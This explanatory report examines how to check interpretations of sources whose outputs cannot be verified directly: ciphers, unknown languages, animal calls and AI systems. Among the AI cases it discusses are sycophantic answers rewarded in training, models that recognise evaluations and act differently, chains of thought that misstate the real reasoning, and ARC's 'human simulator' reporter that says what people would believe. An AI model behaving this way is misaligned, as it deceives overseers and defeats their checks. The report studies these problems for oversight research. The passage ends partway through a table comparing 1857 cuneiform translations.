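# Confirming what a more capable or opaque system means when its outputs cannot be checked directly

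## The problem: reading a source without an answer key

People sometimes have to work out what a message means, or why its sender produced it, when nobody can tell them whether they are right. Scholars do this with inscriptions in lost scripts, and biologists with animal calls. Engineers and auditors now do it with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which may know more than their users and whose inner workings nobody can yet read in full. All of them need a way to tell good readings from bad ones without an answer key.

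In this report, a source is whatever produces the signals, whether a writer, an animal or an AI system. A signal is any output that an observer can record, such as a row of signs, a call or a sentence on a screen. An interpretation is a claim about what a signal means, why the source produced it, or what internal state led to it. A direct check compares the interpretation with the right answer, which the checker knows independently. An indirect check tests something that should be true if the interpretation is right and false if it is wrong. For example, someone who reads a sign on a clay tablet as the numeral ten cannot ask the scribe, but can check whether the column adds up to the total at the bottom.

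### Three questions about one output

Suppose a chatbot tells an engineer that a bridge design is safe. The engineer understands that this means the bridge will carry its load, but it is harder to know why the chatbot said so. It may have worked through the loads, matched the drawing to a similar bridge, or agreed with the engineer because agreement earned high scores in training. The chatbot's internal state is a separate question, because some part of the system may register a flaw in the design even as it outputs the word "safe". With a lost script, the purpose of a text can be easier to work out than its meaning. If a tablet comes from a palace storeroom, we can easily guess that somebody used it to count goods, even though we can't read the words.

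People, like machines, can give explanations that are fluent but wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then, on some trials, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants missed the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and explanations from trials without a swap. The researchers could tell the two kinds apart by checking them directly against their record of the original choices.

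Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, meaning convincing to people, or the reverse. Knowing which state is active is also not enough to know what it does. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out but know nothing about what he did on the night in question.

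Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether someone has interpreted it correctly. An expert may correctly read a royal inscription that claims victory in a battle the king lost. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the reverse case. He tapped out correct answers to sums with his hoof, but the interpretation that he could calculate was wrong. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was picking up cues from the questioner's posture.

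In many cases, people can check an AI system's answer and still not know how the system reached it. The program AlphaFold 2 has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are highly accurate. This is good reason to trust the program's next prediction, but it doesn't support any particular account of what the program does internally.

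### Why the key is missing

An interpreter may be unable to check a source directly because the source is more capable than the interpreter or because it is opaque. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* distinguishes the two. It raises the concern that AI systems will produce scientific results beyond human understanding, which could happen even if engineers could see everything inside the systems. Some answers from a more capable source can still be checked because they are much easier to verify than to find, such as a completed sudoku, but this fails when verifying an answer takes the same skill as producing it.

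Boge, extending work by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, distinguishes three degrees of opacity. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all its relevant elements, essentially opaque if that person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observed in June that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Its post *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers with access can read every internal state of an AI model and change it at will, which they cannot do with a brain. However, they do not know what the numbers that make up those states stand for.

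Asking a source to check its own answers does not replace an answer key. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that such methods cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, because the wrong answers agree with one another. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a similar limit for calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model could give the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence in two situations. Its confidence could match its true success rate in one and, in the other, differ from it by the largest gap the theorem's assumptions allow, which can be the whole scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who sees no true answers observes the same thing in both situations and must give the same estimate of the gap, so the estimate is wrong by at least half the largest gap in at least one of them.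 This holds however capable the evaluator is, even with access to signals from inside the model.

The proof concerns the worst case, so some signals may still track the truth in ordinary models, but relying on one requires grounds for believing that it does. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text cannot verify whether the model is honest about what it knows. The paper proposes using by-products of the computation instead, such as entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. This proposal depends on the paper's claim that, under standard training, a model cannot adjust its entropy without affecting its correctness. Every indirect check needs a link of this kind between the thing tested and the thing claimed, and if the link is false,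 the check is worthless however carefully someone carries it out.

The signal itself may impose two further limits. It may be sparse, meaning there is so little of it that many readings fit, as with a few dozen short inscriptions that only new excavations can add to. It may also be slow, meaning that chances to ask again come rarely, as with an animal that calls once a season or a system that reports once after months of work. A chatbot that writes millions of words a day has neither limit, but it may still be opaque and more capable than its users.

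### A worked example: one word a day

Suppose a sealed system monitors a reservoir and prints one word each morning. On Monday it prints "steady". The designers are gone and left no manual, and the operators have three interpretations. The word may be a report that the water level has not changed since Sunday, or advice to leave the gates as they are. Or it may have nothing to do with the water, because the system repeats whichever word the operators last approved of. Each interpretation's prediction for Tuesday depends on what happens in between.

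| Before Tuesday morning | Report | Advice | Approved word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dry night | "steady" | "steady" | "steady" |
| A storm, with room in the reservoir | another word | "steady" | "steady" |
| A storm, with the reservoir nearly full | another word | another word | "steady" |
| A dry night, after the operators object to "steady" | "steady" | "steady" | another word |

All three readings predict the same word after a dry night, so a second "steady" on Tuesday doesn't favour any of them, and a month of dry nights wouldn't either. No single row separates all three readings, but two rows together can. The operators can test the third reading on any morning by objecting to "steady". One storm while the reservoir has room would then decide between the other two, but with only one word a day, the operators may wait a long time for the right weather.

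### When a check counts

A check counts in favour of an interpretation only if a wrong interpretation would probably have failed it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls this idea severity. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and, if it were false, would very probably not have passed the test so well. The dry nights at the reservoir meet the first requirement but not the second. The same is true of a Clever Hans demonstration when the questioner knows the sum, because the horse would answer correctly whether or not it could calculate.

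Showing that a reading fits the evidence better than one rival is not enough either. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black and fits the claim that 90 per cent are white, but it hardly tests the second claim because it would also fit 30 per cent. The operators could make the same mistake. If the word stays "steady" after the objection, and again after a storm that leaves the reservoir with room to spare, the evidence favours reading the word as advice over both rivals on the list. But a jammed printer, which nobody listed, would produce the same output. Only a change of word when the reservoir is nearly full would count against a jam.

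It also matters when an interpretation is made, because a reader who has already seen the signals can nearly always find a reading that fits them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, recommends fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold counts as failed and cannot be replaced afterwards by a weaker one. New data alone do not solve the problem, since each dry morning's word is new but may not test the reading severely. Mayo (1996) argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that some tests on new evidence are not severe and some severe tests use no new evidence.

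Some statisticians and philosophers reject the standard. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Once the data are in, the stringency of the test does not affect this ratio. Mayo replies that the ratio can then be high for a hypothesis that someone made up afterwards to fit the data. Her objection seems especially strong when there is no answer key, because interpreters usually propose readings after seeing the signals and cannot list all the rival readings. The lack of a full list is a problem for her standard too, because it makes it hard to estimate the chance that a wrong reading would pass. In practice, the best an interpreter can do is often to try the method on material where it should fail and count how often it appears to succeed.

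*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about an AI model's workings should name a stable causal unit, predict what will happen when someone intervenes on it, and specify in advance what would count as failure. It also argues that many current claims do not meet these requirements.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes a text and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It adds a piece, reads the lengthened text and repeats. Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds, for every position in the text, a list of numbers that represents its internal state there: an activation. Barez and colleagues write the usual arrangement as a running sum,

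h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part mainly carries information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms it at each position. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, and some of what a model represents may match no human category, so an English description of an activation may be only approximate.

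Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. They then commonly train it by reward, which means that the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose this procedure, but they don't specify what the model learns from it. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them in entirely different ways. One may use a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

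Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, in what is called a chain of thought. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that 40 AI researchers, some of them from leading laboratories, considered it a rare window into how such systems make decisions and feared losing it. The chain of thought may not record how the model reached its answer, because training that scores only the answer does not require the written steps to be the ones the model relied on. Models may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently during it. An indirect check on an AI system can therefore alter the thing it is meant to measure, a problem that does not arise with inscriptions.

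### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well such checks work comes from several places. Theory deals with how much signal an interpreter needs before only one sensible reading remains, and with whether rival translations might survive all possible evidence, as W. V. O. Quine held in his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. Past decipherments, including the failures, show which readings later finds confirmed, although nobody ran them as experiments. In translation experiments with animal calls and invented languages, researchers can control what the interpreter sees. Researchers also run tests on the internal states of AI models. Some use natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that turn an activation into text and back, and others change a state and record what happens to the output. Some experimenters first plant an answer in a system, such as a hidden goal, so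 that they can score interpretations against it, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose unplanned. Experiments with human judges measure how well people assess a source that knows more than they do. Audits, incident investigations and other records of systems in use come closest to the real problem, but they seldom include the right answer.

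## When signals fix a meaning, and when they cannot

A reader without the key can sometimes be sure of having read a coded message correctly, because a wrong key almost always turns a long message into gibberish. Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out how long the message has to be. One of his examples is the simple substitution cipher, in which the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and keeps to the same replacements throughout. The key is the list of replacements, and there are 26! possible lists, about 4 × 10²⁶. Many of them turn a very short coded text into sensible English. Fewer do so as the text gets longer, and the unicity distance U is the length at which we can expect only one sensible reading to remain:

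U = H(K) / D.

H(K) is the reader's uncertainty about the key before seeing any text. If all keys are equally likely, it is the logarithm of their number, here log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. D is the redundancy of the language, or how much its regularities restrict each letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂(26), or 4.7 bits. In English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because a reader can partly guess it from what came before, as with the *u* after a *q*. D is the difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, and 88 divided by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

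The division works because only about one in 2^(DN) strings of N letters reads as English. A wrong key turns the coded text into something close to a random string, so the expected number of wrong keys that still produce English is about 2^(H(K) − DN). For 20 letters, that is more than 20 million keys, although many differ only in letters the text does not contain and so give the same reading. For 28 letters, the expected number is less than one, and for 40 it is about a trillionth.

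Shannon himself used a lower redundancy for English, 0.7 decimal digits a letter (about 2.3 bits). In his summary he mistakenly gave log₁₀(26!) as about 20, which led him to about 30 letters. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, points out the same mistake in an earlier version of the work and gives the correct value as about 27. With that value and Shannon's redundancy, the formula gives 38 letters. But a short message does not use the whole alphabet, so it does not depend on the whole key. A message with 15 different letters depends on about 19 of the key's 27 digits, and dividing 19 by 0.7 gives 27 letters. Shannon reached the same figure when he corrected for missing letters, and he reported that experiments put the true value between 20 and 30. The simple calculation above falls in that range partly by luck, since it uses a higher redundancy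 and ignores the missing letters.

Shannon also showed how the possible readings narrow with each letter, using a cipher with 26 keys that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. He listed all 26 readings of a five-letter text and computed the probability of each from English letter statistics. After three letters, four readings still had a fair probability. After four letters, two remained, and the wrong one, PERN, was ahead at 63 per cent to 37 for the correct one, CREA. The fifth letter left only CREAS. The formula gives two letters for this cipher, but this text took five because the opening letters of a text have no earlier letters to restrict them.

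Shannon concluded from this that a solution is trustworthy if it works for much more text than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it rests on about that much text or less. In the second case, the analyst may have read the solution into the text. Shannon thought this might have happened with the ciphers that some people claimed to find in Shakespeare.

The formula does not help anyone find the solution. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try half of the possible keys. Solvers succeed because they can test part of a key at a time, for example by checking whether the sign they read as *e* is common enough. If each test halved the number of keys left, 88 tests would be enough.

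### What the formula takes for granted

Shannon assumes that the reader knows what kind of cipher the writer used and, above all, knows the language of the hidden text, because D comes from that language's statistics. A reader who is unsure which of several known languages it is can treat the choice of language as part of the key, and needs only a little more text. A list of 1,000 equally likely languages, each as redundant as English, adds log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to the key, which requires roughly three more letters. If the right language is not on the list, the reader has no statistics for telling sense from gibberish, which is partly why Linear B took so long to decipher. Shannon's example was an intercepted message between Martian invaders, where any probabilities an analyst assigned to the possible messages would be too uncertain to mean anything. In most practical cases, he thought,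 only extreme errors in these probabilities would matter.

Redundancy can also be too low. In a list of random serial numbers, every digit is equally likely, so D is zero and no amount of text reveals the key. Shannon estimated that leaving out the vowels before encoding an English message would make the unicity distance three or four times as long. He also proved that a key stays completely undetermined, however long the text, exactly when decoding with a wrong key always turns a message into another that is just as probable. Beyond ciphers, too, no collection of signals can separate two interpretations if every possible signal is as probable under one as under the other.

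### Translating an unknown language

Nobody has statistics for what whales talk about, if they talk about anything. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask what an interpreter could learn without them. They define the correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both English and the language of sperm whales, would give. A translator's error is the share of whale texts that it translates differently from the mermaid. When English has no words for something, she might have to write "something about echolocation".

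Without a mermaid, the interpreter has a set of whale texts, a set of candidate translators and a prior, which is a rule for rating how plausible any English text would be as a translation. A language model, combined with a description of how whales live, could supply the prior. Such a model's probabilities already reflect more than grammar, as GPT-3 gives "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The interpreter then picks the candidate whose translations, taken together, are most plausible. This works only if the mermaid's translator is among the candidates and the prior gives none of her translations a probability of zero.

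A wrong translator can easily produce one plausible sentence, but it has to repeat its mistake wherever the mistranslated word comes up. In one of the paper's examples, an animal returns from a reef where there were a lot of sea turtles. If a translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin" throughout, GPT-3 gives the passage about a thousandth of the probability it gives the version with "reef", presumably because turtles do not live on the floor of deep basins. The shuffle test for translations, described in a later section, relies on the same kind of coherence.

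Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two simplified models of language. The knowledge graph model treats a language as a network whose points are things speakers can mention and whose links are sentences about two of them. The paper's example has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The interpreter also has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in all of them, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". The other animal that appears with *siarc* is *eog*, so it should be "salmon", and *bennog* should then be "herring", because salmon eat herring.

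In the general version, English has n things to mention and the source language has r of them, but nobody tells the interpreter which ones. The average thing has d links. The agreement α, which measures common ground, runs from 0, where the two networks are unrelated, to 1, where they match on everything they share. With m source sentences, the error is with 99 per cent probability at most a constant times

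log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m).

The second term shrinks as the interpreter collects more sentences. The first does not contain m, so more sentences do not reduce it. It covers ambiguities such as two groups of three animals with the same pattern of who eats whom. An interpreter could swap the groups without making any sentence look wrong. A more complex language has fewer such ambiguities, so the error falls as d rises. The error also falls steeply as common ground increases, because halving α makes the first term four times as large. Offsetting that would take four times as many links per thing.

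Goldwasser and colleagues tested the model on artificial languages with up to nine things in the source and ten in the target, and found that larger source languages were easier to translate accurately. The theorem guarantees nothing for languages this small, because its full formula gives an upper limit on the error far above 100 per cent, even with perfect agreement. With half of all possible links present, the limit drops below 100 per cent only when there are several thousand things to mention. The experiments therefore support the claim that larger languages are easier to translate, but not the theorem's guarantee about the error.

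The common nonsense model makes no assumption about the structure of the source language. It assumes only that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are so absurd that neither whales nor plausible English texts contain them. Suppose these make up a fraction α of all possible texts, scattered at random. A translator that gets a share ε of the texts wrong will turn about a share αε of them into nonsense, so the chance that it gets through m texts without being caught is about e^(−αεm). With |Θ| candidate translators to rule out, the interpreter needs roughly

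m ≈ ln|Θ| / (αε)

texts. This is Shannon's formula in another form, with the uncertainty about the translator on top and the amount that each text removes underneath. If one text in ten is nonsense and it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, getting the error down to 5 per cent takes about 140,000 texts, before allowing for the constant in the full theorem. The source language also needs at least that many different texts.

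According to Goldwasser and colleagues, this is not much more than a learner would need if every text came with its correct translation, because a translator can be far simpler than the languages it connects. It does not need to contain the fact that calves nurse from their mothers, because that knowledge is in the prior. The result is therefore only as good as the prior. If whales often say things that English readers find implausible, the method will select a wrong translator that makes them sound sensible. The theorems also do not account for the computation needed to find the best candidate. Fluent translations that stay consistent over millions of texts would be a good sign, but the paper raises the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

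### When signals come one at a time

When a source produces only a few signals a year, an interpreter can update the odds between two readings after each message. The interpreter multiplies the current odds by the message's Bayes factor, which is the ratio of its probabilities under the two readings. Suppose the odds on a reading start at 1 to 100, and each message is three times as probable if the reading is right. The odds are 81 to 100 after four messages and about 2.4 to 1 after five. After seven, they exceed 19 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 95 per cent. In Shannon's terms, the interpreter starts 6.6 bits short of even odds and gains 1.6 bits with each message.

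The multiplication is valid only if the messages are independent once we fix which reading is right. Suppose a new message has a 0.6 probability of being favourable under the reading and 0.2 under its rival, but half the time the source just repeats its last message. After one favourable message, the chance of another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under the reading and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 under the rival. Each further favourable message in a row therefore multiplies the odds by only 4/3, instead of 3. If the source would send the same message whichever reading is right, its messages don't change the odds.

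| Favourable messages | Odds if independent | Odds if the source often repeats itself | Odds if it sends the same message either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.4 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 7 | 22 to 1 | 0.17 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 14 | 48,000 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 24 | 2.8 billion to 1 | 22 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

Even the column for independent messages is optimistic, because it counts only favourable ones. With the probabilities above, four messages in ten would go against the reading even if it were right, and each of those would halve the odds. On average, it would take about 12 independent messages to reach even odds and about 20 to reach 19 to 1. If the system reports once a month, reaching 19 to 1 would take about 20 months.

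An interpreter who cannot get more messages may still be able to get ones that distinguish better between the possible readings. If the odds start at 100 to 1 against a reading, two messages that each favour it 30 to 1 bring them to 9 to 1 in favour, while six messages at 3 to 1 bring them to only about 7 to 1. For the operators of the reservoir in the previous section, getting such messages means waiting for a storm. To calculate the odds, they would also have to know how probable each word is under each reading, and the calculation would still not account for the jammed printer.

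### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's reply

W. V. O. Quine argued that nothing speakers say could change the relative odds of some competing translations. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit", then says "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes when speakers agree. Even if they agree exactly when a rabbit is in view, Quine argues, the word could refer to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of one.

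The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, while pointing first to an ear and then to a foot. A "yes" would favour whole rabbits only if the linguist already knew which local expression means "is the same as". Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs with", and the speaker's "yes" then fits both translations. Quine concludes that two complete manuals of translation could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still disagree. He later generalised the point. If we reassign every word in a language from its usual object to some other object, and adjust all the predicates to match, every true sentence stays true. This is close to the condition in Shannon's proof, with truth in place of probability.

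Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that the way words combine limits these adjustments. Suppose speakers refuse to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot. The foot is a white rabbit part, so a translator who reads "gavagai" as "rabbit part" has to explain the refusal by reading "white" as "part of a white thing", and then make that reading work wherever else "white" appears. A determined translator can perhaps keep going, but the manual gets longer and more contrived, whereas translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" needs no such changes. Quine agreed that a working linguist would sensibly choose "rabbit", but he thought this was a practical choice that did not show the other manuals to be wrong, since in his view there was no further fact about which manual was right.

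This kind of uncertainty is harmless for many purposes. A hunter who hears "gavagai" will look in the same direction under any of the translations. Quine later said that the rabbit example concerned only what single words refer to. He also held that whole sentences could have rival translations, which might even differ in whether they are true. He reasoned that several theories of the world can fit all possible observations, so a speaker's more theoretical statements could fit several theories too. This claim about sentences is harder to dismiss, but also harder to assess, because nobody has produced two complete translation manuals for a real language that differ in this way.

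Donald Davidson started from the problem that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither cannot work out one without the other. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he describes a companion who sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged where the mast was, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

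Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. If German speakers accept "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby and reject it when it is not, the interpreter can then conclude that the sentence is true when it is raining. Without this assumption, the sentence could mean that the sun is shining, and the speakers could always be wrong about the weather. Davidson considers the assumption necessary because if we found that someone was wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think we had understood them.

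Charity rules out many translations but leaves both "rabbit" and "rabbit parts" open, because speakers come out equally right under either. Davidson accepted this and compared the remaining choice to that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The prior in the whale theory is a numerical form of charity, since it favours translations that English readers would find believable. Both work badly when the source knows more than the interpreter, because some of its true statements will look false, and an interpreter who always looks for agreement will mistranslate them as things the interpreter already believes. Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that interpreters should instead attribute the beliefs that someone in the speaker's position could be expected to have. This allows for mistakes and superior knowledge, but the interpreter has to know what the source could observe. Charity and Grandy's principle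 also assume that the source normally says what it takes to be true, which may not hold for a chatbot trained on approval.

### Goals and mistakes

The same difficulty arises when an observer tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

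p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Further watching therefore cannot help, and they show that the observer still cannot recover R. For any behaviour and any reward function there is a planner that connects them, if only because a planner can ignore its goal and produce the same actions regardless. Suppose a father loses every game of chess to his young daughter. All of these explanations fit:

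| What he wants | How he goes about it |
|---|---|
| His daughter to win | He picks good moves for that purpose |
| To win himself | He always picks the worst moves for that purpose |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine |
| To make exactly these moves | He does what he wants at every turn |

Choosing the simplest explanation gives no good reason to think that he wants his daughter to win rather than the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanations that he follows a fixed routine with no goal, or that he wants exactly what he does, are hardly longer than that description. Reversing both the goal and the planner in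 the first row gives the second row, and changes the length by only a few symbols.

The paper argues, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. To be accurate, the sensible explanation would have to specify in detail how people go wrong. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and a full account would have to say why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like reversing a goal take little code. That seems a modest requirement, since someone would have to design a language specially to violate it.

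The result matters most for building machines that help people get what they want. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever such a machine does, it cannot rule out some goal under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. Researchers can write such assumptions into a program. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This gives usable answers, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the program treats the mistake as a preference. People's assumptions about one another probably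 work because people are alike, so there is less reason to expect them to hold for an octopus or an AI system.

Another approach is to examine the system's internal procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But this works only if we know which parts of the procedure stand for cards, for Bob and for winning, so we would still have to establish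 what her internal states mean.

The formalism also allows a test that passive observation does not, because two explanations that agree on p(R) generally imply different behavior under a different goal. If someone could give the father a new goal, such as a draw, he would go on losing if his planner followed a fixed routine, start playing for a draw if it served his goals, and avoid draws if it always picked the worst moves for his goal. The test requires changing the goal and knowing what the new goal is, which is rarely possible with people but sometimes possible with a model that researchers train themselves.

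### What the system knows and what a person would believe

Questions about goals may have no agreed answer, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, found a similar problem with plain questions of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The video would look fine, yet the predictor must somehow represent the trick to predict the picture correctly.

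Developers could try to get at this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. On the training cases a person would believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. If the people who supply the answers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistakes. The two reporters also give different answers when a trick is good enough to fool people, which is when the reporter's answer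 matters most.

This case has a right answer, unlike Quine's rabbit parts, because the diamond is either in the room or not. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions of this kind, so better training data ought to help. They consider several ways to get it and look for a case where each would fail. One way is for a person to secretly stage a theft that other people would miss, then supply the true answer. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

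AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. However, explaining a discovery to people may take far more computing than training a predictor that uses it, so the predictor could keep using physics that people haven't yet learned. The most ambitious proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. But the most accurate picture might not include diamonds or thieves, in which case people couldn't use it to answer questions about them.

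These are worst cases, because ARC drops a strategy as soon as someone can describe a coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The argument shows that correct answers to questions people can check do not guarantee honest answers to the rest. Training might still not usually produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two would result from training.

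If translating the predictor's state takes less computation than simulating a person, and training favours solutions that need less computation, then training should produce the direct translator. But translation could take more computation than simulation, since a predictor that represents the world in an alien way might be very hard to translate. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the grounds that an honest reporter responds to details that the video does not show. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without depending on what had actually happened to the diamond.

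Christiano and colleagues also suggest that if people found the true match between a predictor's internal states and familiar objects, it might be obviously right. Shannon's reasoning gives this some support, because a short dictionary that makes sense of a huge number of states is unlikely to do so by accident. But consistency alone would not rule out a human simulator, whose answers also describe a believable world. Without an assumption about what training favours, the only way to tell the true match from a human simulator is to find cases where the checker knows the truth but even the most careful observer the system could imitate would be fooled.

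## What deciphered scripts and false decipherments show

Decipherers cannot run a test to which they already know the answer, because everyone who knew it is long dead. They can still set up a check before they know its result, and a few did. Other people were just as convinced by their own readings, which turned out to be wrong.

### Four translations of one inscription

By the 1850s a few scholars claimed they could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia. Scribes wrote it in cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks in clay. Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Sir Henry Rawlinson, a British officer, had worked out the sounds of many signs with help from inscriptions that repeated one text in three languages, including Old Persian, which scholars could already read. Many people did not believe their results. They held that a sign could stand for different syllables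 in different words, so a sceptic could suspect them of trying syllables until a sensible word came out.

In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who also studied cuneiform, sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed packet containing his translation of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. He had worked from an early printed copy of the signs. Rawlinson was going to publish his own version, and Talbot expected doubters to attribute any later agreement to Rawlinson's authority, so he asked the Society to keep the packet sealed for the time being. He thought the inscription suited the comparison because it jumped between subjects and was full of names and specific facts.

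At Rawlinson's suggestion, the Society also asked him, Hincks and Jules Oppert, another cuneiform scholar, to send sealed translations of the same text. It appointed examiners to compare all four translations, including Talbot's. Rawlinson translated all 54 paragraphs, and Talbot left out passages he found obscure. Hincks had time for 28 paragraphs, and Oppert, who worked from his own imperfect copy, had time for 21.

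The Royal Asiatic Society later printed the versions in parallel columns. Three of them cover a passage in which the king marches across the Euphrates, and a shorter one about an earlier campaign:

| Subject | Rawlinson | Talbot | Oppert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places or peoples on the march | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Kings who joined forces against him | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Country he crossed | mountains and unopened roads | rocky ascents and steep hills | marshes of illness and plains of fever |
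| What he arranged for his army | bridges | roads or bridges | food |
| Enemy soldiers in the earlier campaign | 4,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Foreign gods he carried off | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| What he took besides the gods | movable goods | women | captives and herds |

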